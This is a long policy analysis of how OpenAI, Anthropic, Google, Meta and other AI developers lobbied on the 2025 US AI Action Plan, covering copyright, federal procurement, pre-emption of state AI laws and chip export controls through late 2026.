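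The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, asked the White House in *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025) to adopt the group's definition of open-source AI. The White House used "open-source" and "open-weight" together without adopting that definition. This suited Meta, whose Llama licences had restrictions that the Open Source Initiative did not accept as open source.

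Meta got a policy that many others had also requested. Meta may still have helped secure it, because a company that had released the best-known American open models could show officials that the policy was workable. The public record does not distinguish Meta's influence from that of the others.

### Copyright

Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it copyrighted, usually without paying. They argue that this is fair use, a US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, especially when the result is new and different. Publishers, authors and film studios have sued them over it.

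OpenAI presented fair use as part of the race with China. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google's letter also defended fair use. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta used the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to justify policies they had been lobbying for before it became well known. That is good evidence for the race critique, because the companies were using a new argument for an old request.

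The White House left copyright out of the plan. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary for companies, listed the omission among its main points. Matthew Sparks, writing for Georgetown Law, called it a "surprising snub". He thought the entertainment industry, which spent more than $74.7 million on lobbying and political donations in 2024, might have offset the developers' influence.

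The plan may have avoided copyright for other reasons. Courts decide whether a particular use is fair, and a White House plan cannot bind them. Sparks wrote that OpenAI wanted protection from copyright lawsuits, but the company's letter was worded more carefully. In it, OpenAI asked officials to resist foreign copyright rules, check whether American companies had enough data, open up government data, and intervene in lawsuits "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". The White House did recommend wider access to government data. It also had a political reason to avoid copyright, since many people who answered its call for comments regarded AI training as theft.

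At the plan's launch, Trump spoke more openly than his officials, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. He sympathized with the developers, but they still had no policy on the issue.

By then judges had begun to disagree. In February 2025 one ruled that a company had not made fair use of copyrighted legal summaries to train a research tool, though the tool did not generate text. In June another ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought. Another judge in the same district criticised his reasoning. Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books, and later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

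In 2026 the White House returned to the subject in its proposed national framework. Rallies' *Trump Unveils National AI Framework for Data Center Power Permitting*, a short notice for investors, lists "intellectual property protection" among the framework's measures. The phrase could appeal to both sides, since it could mean protecting studios' films or protecting developers from studios' legal claims. Congress has not settled the question.

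### The government as a customer

Developers want the government to buy their products as well as to leave them alone. Anthropic proposed that officials find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it, which would in effect give every worker an assistant. The White House's plan recommended that agencies give all employees whose work could benefit access to frontier language models and training in how to use them. This is among the closest matches between a developer's letter and the plan. It could also be lucrative for developers, since the federal civilian workforce alone has about two million people.

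OpenAI's main complaint was about FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies can use them. OpenAI said approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for a commercial customer. It suggested a faster route for companies that met certain criteria, which could include having their own model in the top 20 of a recognised test.

Most start-ups would fail that test, because they build products on other companies' models. The test is one of the few ideas in the two letters that would openly favour leading laboratories over smaller firms, as the entrenchment critique predicts. But OpenAI offered it only as an example, and was also trying to enter a market dominated by older suppliers. It wanted agencies to buy from frontier laboratories and "not just their legacy IT providers". The White House did not mention FedRAMP in the plan, but proposed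 a toolbox from which any agency could choose among several models. This would help smaller suppliers more than a top-20 rule would.

The White House recommended that agencies buy only from developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for this condition, and nothing like it appears in the passages that the two studies quote from other developers' letters. Sparks saw it as a nod to Republican voters who distrust Silicon Valley. It also resembles Trump's December 2023 promise to stop companies from using AI for censorship. Skadden warned that nobody yet knew how officials would decide whether a model was biased.

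This is the plan's clearest example of a measure that developers did not request, and it puts a condition on them. The plan also recommends that the Defense Department sign agreements giving it priority access to companies' computing power in a national emergency. The agreements would mostly affect cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had proposed them.

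Some unrequested measures also favoured developers. The White House told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to review investigations begun under Biden in case they burdened AI innovation. The commission had opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's letter did not mention it, though the company may have asked for the review elsewhere.

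### Anthropic's request for transparency

In March, Anthropic asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models, and to move towards a common standard. It also thought developers should have to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical risks to national security, but the government did not yet have such evidence. This timing complicates the common account that Anthropic asked for transparency rules and was refused.

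On the day the plan came out, Anthropic called for "basic AI development transparency requirements", including public reports on safety tests, and regretted that the White House had not done more. Anthropic had already published its own proposal for such rules, so the request predated the plan. But the July request was firmer than the one in Anthropic's March letter, and using the July wording to describe the March request would overstate what the government refused. The plan did not address the subject in either form.

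Even so, Anthropic was pleased with the plan and said many of its recommendations "reflect" the company's March letter. But a company's satisfaction with a policy is poor evidence of how much it got. Anthropic had reasons to claim credit, and some of its examples overstate how closely the plan follows its letter. It praised the White House for asking the budget office to deal with "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles", but those words come from Anthropic's own letter and are not in the plan.

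### The Harvard study of 10,068 comments

Carvão and colleagues used a language model to label each comment with up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" or "national security hawk", then corrected some errors by hand. The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and grouped the rest into 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from what the researchers called civil society.

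That last group is too mixed to represent the public interest. It includes individuals, universities and charities, but also banks, PepsiCo and trade associations that lobby for technology companies. The instructions to the model also shaped the results, because any respondent who stressed American leadership in international competition was to be labeled a national security hawk. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a respondent could get that label just by answering the question.

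The filter could also remove real opinions. One discarded comment said AI had no place in America's future and called it a "huckster scam", which is useless to someone drafting a plan but is still an opinion about policy. Another 463 comments had only one label. The researchers describe these as deeply distrustful and say a dominant theme was the use of creative work without permission.

The study is a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. The team finished it in June 2025, a month before the plan appeared, so it can show what people wanted but not whom the White House listened to. It found a wide gap between industry and the rest on state laws and accountability.

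### The Georgetown study of companies and the plan

Dinesh collected 36 comments that AI companies had sent to federal agencies on various matters, and compared those about the Action Plan with its final text, topic by topic. He concluded that the companies had successfully advocated for several provisions. But he also found that the White House chose stricter chip enforcement than Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted.

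The study relies on close reading and has no scoring system. It does not compare companies with think tanks, charities or members of the public, so it cannot show whether companies did better than anyone else. Some of its matches are also loose. Dinesh pairs Anthropic's request for national security testing with a recommendation to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The plan's later recommendation to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities is a much better match. He also describes the threat to withhold funds from states as "functionally enacting federal preemption", but a state that gives up the money can keep its law.

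He rules out coincidence mainly because, he argues, the Administrative Procedure Act required officials to consider every relevant comment that arrived on time. That duty applies when an agency makes a rule, and it did not cover the White House's request for information. The source he cites is a guide to rulemaking.

Dinesh's study is more useful as a list of similarities than as proof of influence. These objections weaken his wetlands example least, because it relies on an unusual detail and not on the legal argument.

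### Who wrote the plan

Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a policy adviser in the White House science office, as its main staff drafter.

Ball came from the Mercatus Center, which also published Mehra's legal case against Biden's order. He had written the 2025 framework for private governance of AI that argued against a central regulator. His record suggests that he would have favoured light regulation without a developer's letter. Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers. Sacks co-hosted the *All-In* podcast, which organised the launch event with the Hill and Valley Forum, a group that connects technology investors with politicians.

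These ties are more to investors and suppliers than to the six developers. Sacks publicly attacked Anthropic three months after signing a plan that Anthropic had praised. But officials with such careers may have shared the industry's view of regulation before any letter arrived, and counting letters would not reveal that.

The White House used the entrenchment critique to defend its approach. The plan's introduction quotes Vice President Vance's warning that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

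### Letters from outside the industry

If the developers' letters shaped the plan, they should match it better than letters from groups with no products to sell. The Institute for Progress's letter is a good test because it covers many of the same subjects in detail over 14 pages. Its requests fell under six headings: data centres, open models, research on reliability and security, testing for national security, foreign talent and export controls. The White House took up at least part of what it asked for under five of them.

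The think tank got more of what it wanted on research than the two developers did. It wanted a large federal effort, perhaps run through defence agencies, on interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers. The White House recommended a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack under the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for federal research of this kind in March, although Anthropic welcomed it in July. The White House also met the think tank's request for more secure government data centres, at least in the form of new technical standards.

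It asked for easier visas and green cards for AI researchers, but the plan has no such measure. That omission fits the official-agenda explanation, since Trump had campaigned on restricting immigration. It also proposed cash prizes for open models, which the plan left out.

Letters like this can easily overlap with White House documents by coincidence. The institute and the White House both mention that AI can read ancient scrolls, which was widely reported news. The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, asked for more investment in "AI Centers of Excellence", and the White House used the same phrase. This is weak evidence of influence, because the government had been using "centers of excellence" for years.

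Civil rights groups got much less of what they asked for. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable checks for bias. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, wanted the public to have a say before agencies buy AI systems. The White House recommended neither, and it told the government's standards body to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

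How closely a letter matched the plan depended less on whether the sender sold AI than on whether it already shared the administration's aims. A think tank that wanted faster building and American leadership did about as well as OpenAI or Anthropic, while groups that wanted enforceable rights got almost nothing. This weakens the claim that the developers' March letters produced the plan, though the developers may have helped persuade officials to adopt those aims years earlier.

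### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

The bias condition progressed fastest because one of the orders Trump signed alongside the plan instructed agencies to apply it. In a September 2025 letter to the Army and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), senators wrote that the Clean Water Act directions in the plan and in Trump's order on data-centre permits "could undermine environmental protections" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2025).

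The Army Corps has since announced a nationwide permit route for data centres, so Meta's request has gone from partly granted to granted. NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the change, objects in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* that the Corps did not assess the particular effects of data centres. Its objection has a legal basis, because the Clean Water Act allows general permits only for activities that do minimal harm.

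In January 2026 the EPA proposed limiting the power of states and tribes to protect their waters when they review projects that need federal permits. The agency said this would speed up energy and AI projects, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The AI justification was new, but Trump's first administration had issued a rule on the same subject in 2020, which Biden's administration reversed in 2023.

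The refused requests have made little progress. Congress has passed no law on training data or on developers' safety reports, and the government has not adopted Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target, whose deadline is only a year away. Many of the plan's other recommendations are hard to assess, because an agency told to "convene" experts can comply by holding one short meeting.

In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for other agencies, reached an agreement that made Meta's Llama models easier for every federal department to use (GSA 2025). Meta had asked for a larger place for open models in federal procurement, so it got a specific benefit as well as a favorable paragraph in the Action Plan. Meta's own commitment to open models then weakened, and by August 2026 it was mixing open releases with proprietary ones, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open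 source AI models again* (2026).

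## Federal pre-emption of state AI laws

In the Action Plan, the White House threatened to limit funding for states whose AI rules it disliked. OpenAI and Google had asked for a stronger measure, a federal law that would override state AI laws. Officials and members of Congress have since made six attempts at similar measures, but none has yet led Congress or a court to override a state AI law.

### The requests of March 2025

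OpenAI proposed that companies share information about their models with the government and let officials test them, on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis. In return, those companies would get a quicker path to federal contracts, classified intelligence about threats, and protection from state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI's example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the previous September. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that pre-emption would take an act of Congress.

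The government stood to gain little from this because, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, most leading developers had already volunteered for such testing under Biden. The scope of the relief was also unclear. OpenAI introduced it as relief from 781 state AI bills, but the protection it described covered only rules on frontier models, and probably very few of the bills dealt with those.

OpenAI's main argument was that state laws would benefit China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same is true of federal laws, so this is an argument against regulating American developers at all, and does little to show that the federal government should regulate them instead of the states.

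Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support legislation pre-empting state laws that affect frontier models, with a single national framework focused on security in their place. It did not limit this protection from state laws to developers that volunteered.

The investors at Andreessen Horowitz wanted much the same division of labour. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) proposed that the federal government lead in regulating AI models while states police harmful conduct within their borders. They argued that complicated rules hurt start-ups most because some have no lawyer on staff. If they are right, the entrenchment critique does not explain this request well. Fifty different sets of rules would hinder small rivals, so a large developer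 that wanted to keep them out would not have asked for pre-emption.

Other developers said less about pre-emption. Meta spent most of its letter on open models, according to Platformer. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention pre-emption, and that Amazon complained about a "growing patchwork" without explicitly asking for pre-emption. Dinesh, however, lists Amazon among the companies that did.

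### The ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a pause on state AI laws at the hearing where Altman testified in May 2025. Altman told him he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). That month the House passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

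The House's ban differed from what OpenAI and Google had requested in March. Both wanted protection from state rules on frontier models, and Google also wanted a federal framework to replace those rules. The ban covered most state rules on AI and put nothing in their place. It was closer to the "learning period" that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed in 2024. The developers' letters are therefore a doubtful source for the provision, although it is the closest Congress has come to granting their request.

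Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority, but everything in it has to affect federal money, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants. His text of 5 June applied the condition to $500 million of new money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that later wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

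Companies mostly left the lobbying to trade associations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. One of them, INCOMPAS, lobbied on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. None of the four would comment to the Financial Times, whose report AppleInsider relayed. Microsoft's silence in March is therefore weak evidence of what it wanted by June. Meta also funds American Edge, a lobbying group that told Punchbowl News it was spending seven figures on advertisements for the moratorium, as Obsolete reported.

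Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times article quoted by The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" that would keep state legislators from acting while offering no national plan. He did not object to pre-emption itself, and in October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic had long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether states should have to stop regulating AI before Congress had written rules of its own.

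The opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release that gives Cantwell's account. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted child safety laws and a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in moving to delete the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

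The moratorium had more support than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete it, and only hours earlier it had seemed likely to survive. The vote shows that it could not pass without Blackburn's support, but not how many other senators disliked it.

### Why the president could not do it alone

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law, but an executive order is neither a statute nor a treaty. Congress can pre-empt a state law by saying so, by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, or by passing a statute that the state law contradicts. An agency's rule can also override state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. Since there is no comprehensive federal AI statute, there is little federal law for state AI laws to contradict.

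The White House can still put pressure on states by withholding grants, suing, and encouraging agencies to claim powers over AI under older statutes, and it has tried all three. In the Action Plan, it told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, to evaluate state AI rules. TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, responded that the commission had no statutory authority to pre-empt them.

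In the autumn of 2025 Republican leaders tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. He told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money left over after networks are built. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast.

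The order creates no new law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The threat to funding is also limited, because Congress controls federal spending, agencies can add conditions to grants only where a statute allows it, and a state that can do without the money can ignore the threat.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law. Even if the commission adopts the statement, it will not bind the courts, which will decide whether it is right.

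Colorado is the only state where this pressure may have changed a law. Its 2024 act covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to the public. According to EPIC, the new act drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably made the legislature act sooner, but Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the original act, and the state had already delayed it. The original act also dealt with discrimination, whereas OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from laws about frontier models.

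### The laws developers fought and the laws they accepted

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. After obtaining amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models.

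California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but not to undergo outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before the signing, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined a federal or European scheme, a request similar to its offer to the White House.

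New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support but repeated that they wanted a federal law. A political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out to defeat the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but legislators considering similar bills in other states might not distinguish between the two.

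| Developer | Pre-emption in its March 2025 letter | The 2025 moratorium | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for it, for companies in a voluntary scheme | Altman complained to Cruz of 50 sets of rules | Opposed SB 1047; sought an exemption route in SB 53; supported RAISE |
| Google | Asked for it, for frontier models | Lobbied through INCOMPAS | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Wrote mostly about open models | Lobbied through INCOMPAS; funds American Edge | Opposed SB 1047; called SB 53 a positive step |
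| Microsoft | Did not mention it | Lobbied through INCOMPAS | No clear public position on these laws |
| Anthropic | Did not mention it | Opposed | Leaned towards SB 1047 once amended; endorsed SB 53; supported RAISE |
| xAI | No letter among the 45 in the Harvard study | No clear public position | Sued over Colorado's act; Musk backed SB 1047 |

Developers other than Anthropic and Musk fought the bill that provided for audits and lawsuits, but some of them accepted laws requiring disclosure. Most of the leading companies already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 required few changes from them. In the 2024 interviews by Wei and colleagues, a former congressional staffer predicted that large companies would want the law to copy what they already do.

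Companies also worked against new laws after accepting earlier ones. By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In September, *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount* reported that Meta had started a political committee to support state candidates who favour AI development.

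States have continued to pass AI laws, including SB 315 in Illinois and, in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405 in California. Both California laws began as proposals for independent checks on AI. SB 813 proposed that private bodies verify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors. Audits were among the parts of SB 1047 that most worried its opponents, and Congress is now considering limits on state laws about audits, among other subjects.

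### From a freeze to a floor

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". The request was part of a four-page framework, which Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* described as breaking no new ground. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), counted more than two dozen recommendations in the framework but found no detail on how to turn them into legislation.

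Obernolte and Trahan supplied some detail in June with a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Unlike the moratorium, it paired limits on state laws with a federal duty for developers, roughly what Amodei had said was missing in 2025.

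The FRONTIER Act, which the two members introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Biden used in Order 14110. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that use AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, the trade group CCIA was not among the nine organisations whose praise for the bill Trahan's office published.

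After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan proposed changing section 9(b) to "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave stricter ones in force. According to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models.

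A federal floor would be a bad deal for a developer, which would take on the federal duties and still have to follow California's rules wherever they were stricter. According to Keith, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that the goal is "a harmonized national approach", not pre-emption "for its own sake". A floor would achieve that only if the federal standard were so strict that no state wanted to exceed it. Butler proposed such a standard on the same panel, saying Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

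The narrow pre-emption that Google requested may still have a chance. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to leave states in charge of protecting consumers, workers and children. It accepted that the federal government should oversee national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Dangerous frontier models are the obvious example of these.

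### Why a popular request failed

Pre-emption failed despite support from OpenAI, Google, leading investors, several trade groups and a president whose party controlled both houses of Congress. This is strong evidence that large developers cannot simply dictate federal policy.

One reason is that pre-emption would take power from governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who are well organised and have allies in the Senate. The consumers in Stigler's theory, by contrast, each lose too little to fight back.

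Another reason is that Congress passes very few technology laws, which has also spared developers licences and compulsory safety reports. State laws may burden developers less than the number of bills suggests. CCIA's own analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12%. Most of those laws probably don't concern the training of frontier models.

Developers have done better where one person could decide than in Congress. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul softened the RAISE Act before signing it, and Trump ordered lawsuits against state AI laws without a new statute from Congress. Each had their own reasons, and Newsom later signed a law that Anthropic had endorsed and much of the industry had not. But a company that wants to influence AI policy may get more from persuading a governor than from spending millions on lobbying Congress, and its federal lobbying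 reports would not show that work.

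## Chip export controls, where the developers disagreed

Unlike pre-emption, most changes to export controls do not need a vote in Congress, because the Commerce Department can make them itself. Officials could have quickly given the developers what they wanted, but the developers wanted different things.

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and until recently it refused applications by default. The aim is to slow Chinese work on advanced AI by limiting its computing power. The controls had two gaps. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, such as the H20, that fell just below the limits, and smugglers could buy stronger chips in other countries and send them to China.

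The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, tried to close the second gap with a licence requirement for the whole world, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. How much a country could buy depended on its group, or tier:

- Tier 1, the United States and 18 close allies, had few limits.
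- Tier 2, most of the world, had a cap of 50,000 advanced chips per country, which an agreement with the US government could double, according to Digital Policy Alert.
- Tier 3, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, could buy almost nothing.

A large cloud company could get blanket approval for its data centres abroad if it kept at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Order 14110, but not of open weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

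### What the companies asked for

Anthropic wanted the rule to be stricter. A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and the order did not count towards the country's cap. Thirty such buyers could therefore have imported more chips than the cap allowed. Anthropic asked for a lower limit on these orders and more money for the bureau's enforcement. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they hosted data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Separately, it asked officials to control exports of the H20.

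OpenAI wanted to abolish the country caps and keep the three tiers, but move many more countries into the first, leaving in the second only those that had failed to stop chips from being diverted to China. It was much stricter on China itself, and suggested extending the controls to chips for large-scale inference (running a trained model) and reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error). The H20 fits that description, though OpenAI did not name it. The two companies therefore disagreed less about China than about the tiers.

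Microsoft and Google run data centres around the world, so the caps limited their own growth. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025), Brad Smith asked the government to abolish the caps and the second tier of countries, which included Switzerland, Poland, Israel and India. He wanted to keep the rule's security standards for data centres and its restrictions on how adversaries could use them. Google complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It also wanted the export-control bureau to get more funding and use AI to catch smugglers.

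Meta asked the government to exempt open models from export controls, according to Dinesh. The rule already exempted open weights, so Meta was asking to keep that exemption. In 2024, it had told the NTIA that restricting open releases would let other countries take the lead, The Decoder reported.

Nvidia opposed the rule outright and called it "misguided" on the day it came out. Jensen Huang later argued that the controls on China had failed because they pushed Chinese customers towards domestic chip makers such as Huawei.

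Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted how far apart the largest companies were. Most of them still cited competition with China to make their case. Anthropic warned that more chips would help China build powerful AI, while Smith called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector", because customers who could not buy American chips would buy Chinese ones. Competition with China can be used to argue for tighter or looser controls, so one can infer little from a developer's use of the argument about which policy it wants.

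### The rule's withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the burden on companies, and the damage to relations with "dozens of countries" that the rule put in the second tier. Officials decided before they had all the public comments, which were also due by 15 May. Google had promised to submit a detailed analysis by that date.

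The withdrawal went further than OpenAI or Microsoft had asked, since both wanted a revised rule, and it suited Nvidia best. The bureau promised a replacement and meanwhile issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models, and ways to spot illegal resale. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, these changes added to the checks companies had to make but also opened up AI business with countries the rule would have limited.

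A year later, the withdrawal was still not legally complete. Miller &amp; Chevalier (2026) noted that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations but that the bureau was not enforcing it. A later administration could try to revive the rule without writing a new one, though companies would probably challenge the sudden change in court.

### Enforcement, chip locations and exports

The Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to explore ways of verifying where chips are, so that officials could notice if, for example, a chip sold to Malaysia turned up in China. It also recommended a joint enforcement effort with the intelligence agencies. According to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan*, it called for wider controls on the components of chipmaking machines and closer coordination with allies. BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports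 to China* noted that the plan gave few details of how these measures would work.

OpenAI had made the request closest to the White House's idea of checking chip locations. It wanted the government to help develop "hardware-enabled mechanisms", security features built into chips, to stop buyers from passing the chips on. But the White House could have taken the idea from Congress, where Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May 2025 to require location checks.

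On the day the plan came out, Trump also ordered a programme to export "full-stack" American AI, meaning packages of chips, models, software and services that a foreign government or company could buy together. On 16 March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). OpenAI had asked for a strategy of "exporting democratic AI", and Microsoft also wanted to sell more abroad. However, Smith credited the aim of bringing American AI to the world to Vice President Vance, who had spoken about it in Paris before either company made its request. The match between the companies' requests and the programme is therefore weak evidence that they influenced it.

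### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Anthropic had asked for this control five weeks earlier, but the leaders of the House committee on China had already urged it in January. About three months after the requirement began, in July, officials told Nvidia that they would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

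Anthropic objected on the day the Action Plan appeared. Its argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Huawei's chips could do more arithmetic per second than the H20, but a model generating an answer constantly fetches data from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. According to Anthropic, no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory speed, and Huawei was struggling to produce enough chips of any kind. The newest models also "reason" at length before they answer, which makes chips that are good at running models more valuable.

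Nvidia's main counter-argument was that China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them, while a ban would give Huawei a protected market. Anthropic replied that the Chinese government would pursue self-reliance whatever America sold. The disagreement is partly about how Chinese officials behave, and later events fit Anthropic's view somewhat better. After Trump allowed sales of a stronger chip, Mayer Brown (2026) still described China's willingness to buy American AI chips as uncertain.

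That chip was the H200, Nvidia's second-best at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The law firm Pillsbury explains that a rule of 15 January 2026 put this into effect by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration relied on a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going to China.

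A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By then, some members of Congress were more interested in Chinese companies' use of restricted chips through cloud services abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described this combination as "mixed signals". The Commerce Department addressed the cloud problem in its interim rule of 16 November 2026. As of late 2026, US policy makes it easier for Chinese companies to get permission to buy H200s and harder for them to rent restricted chips overseas.

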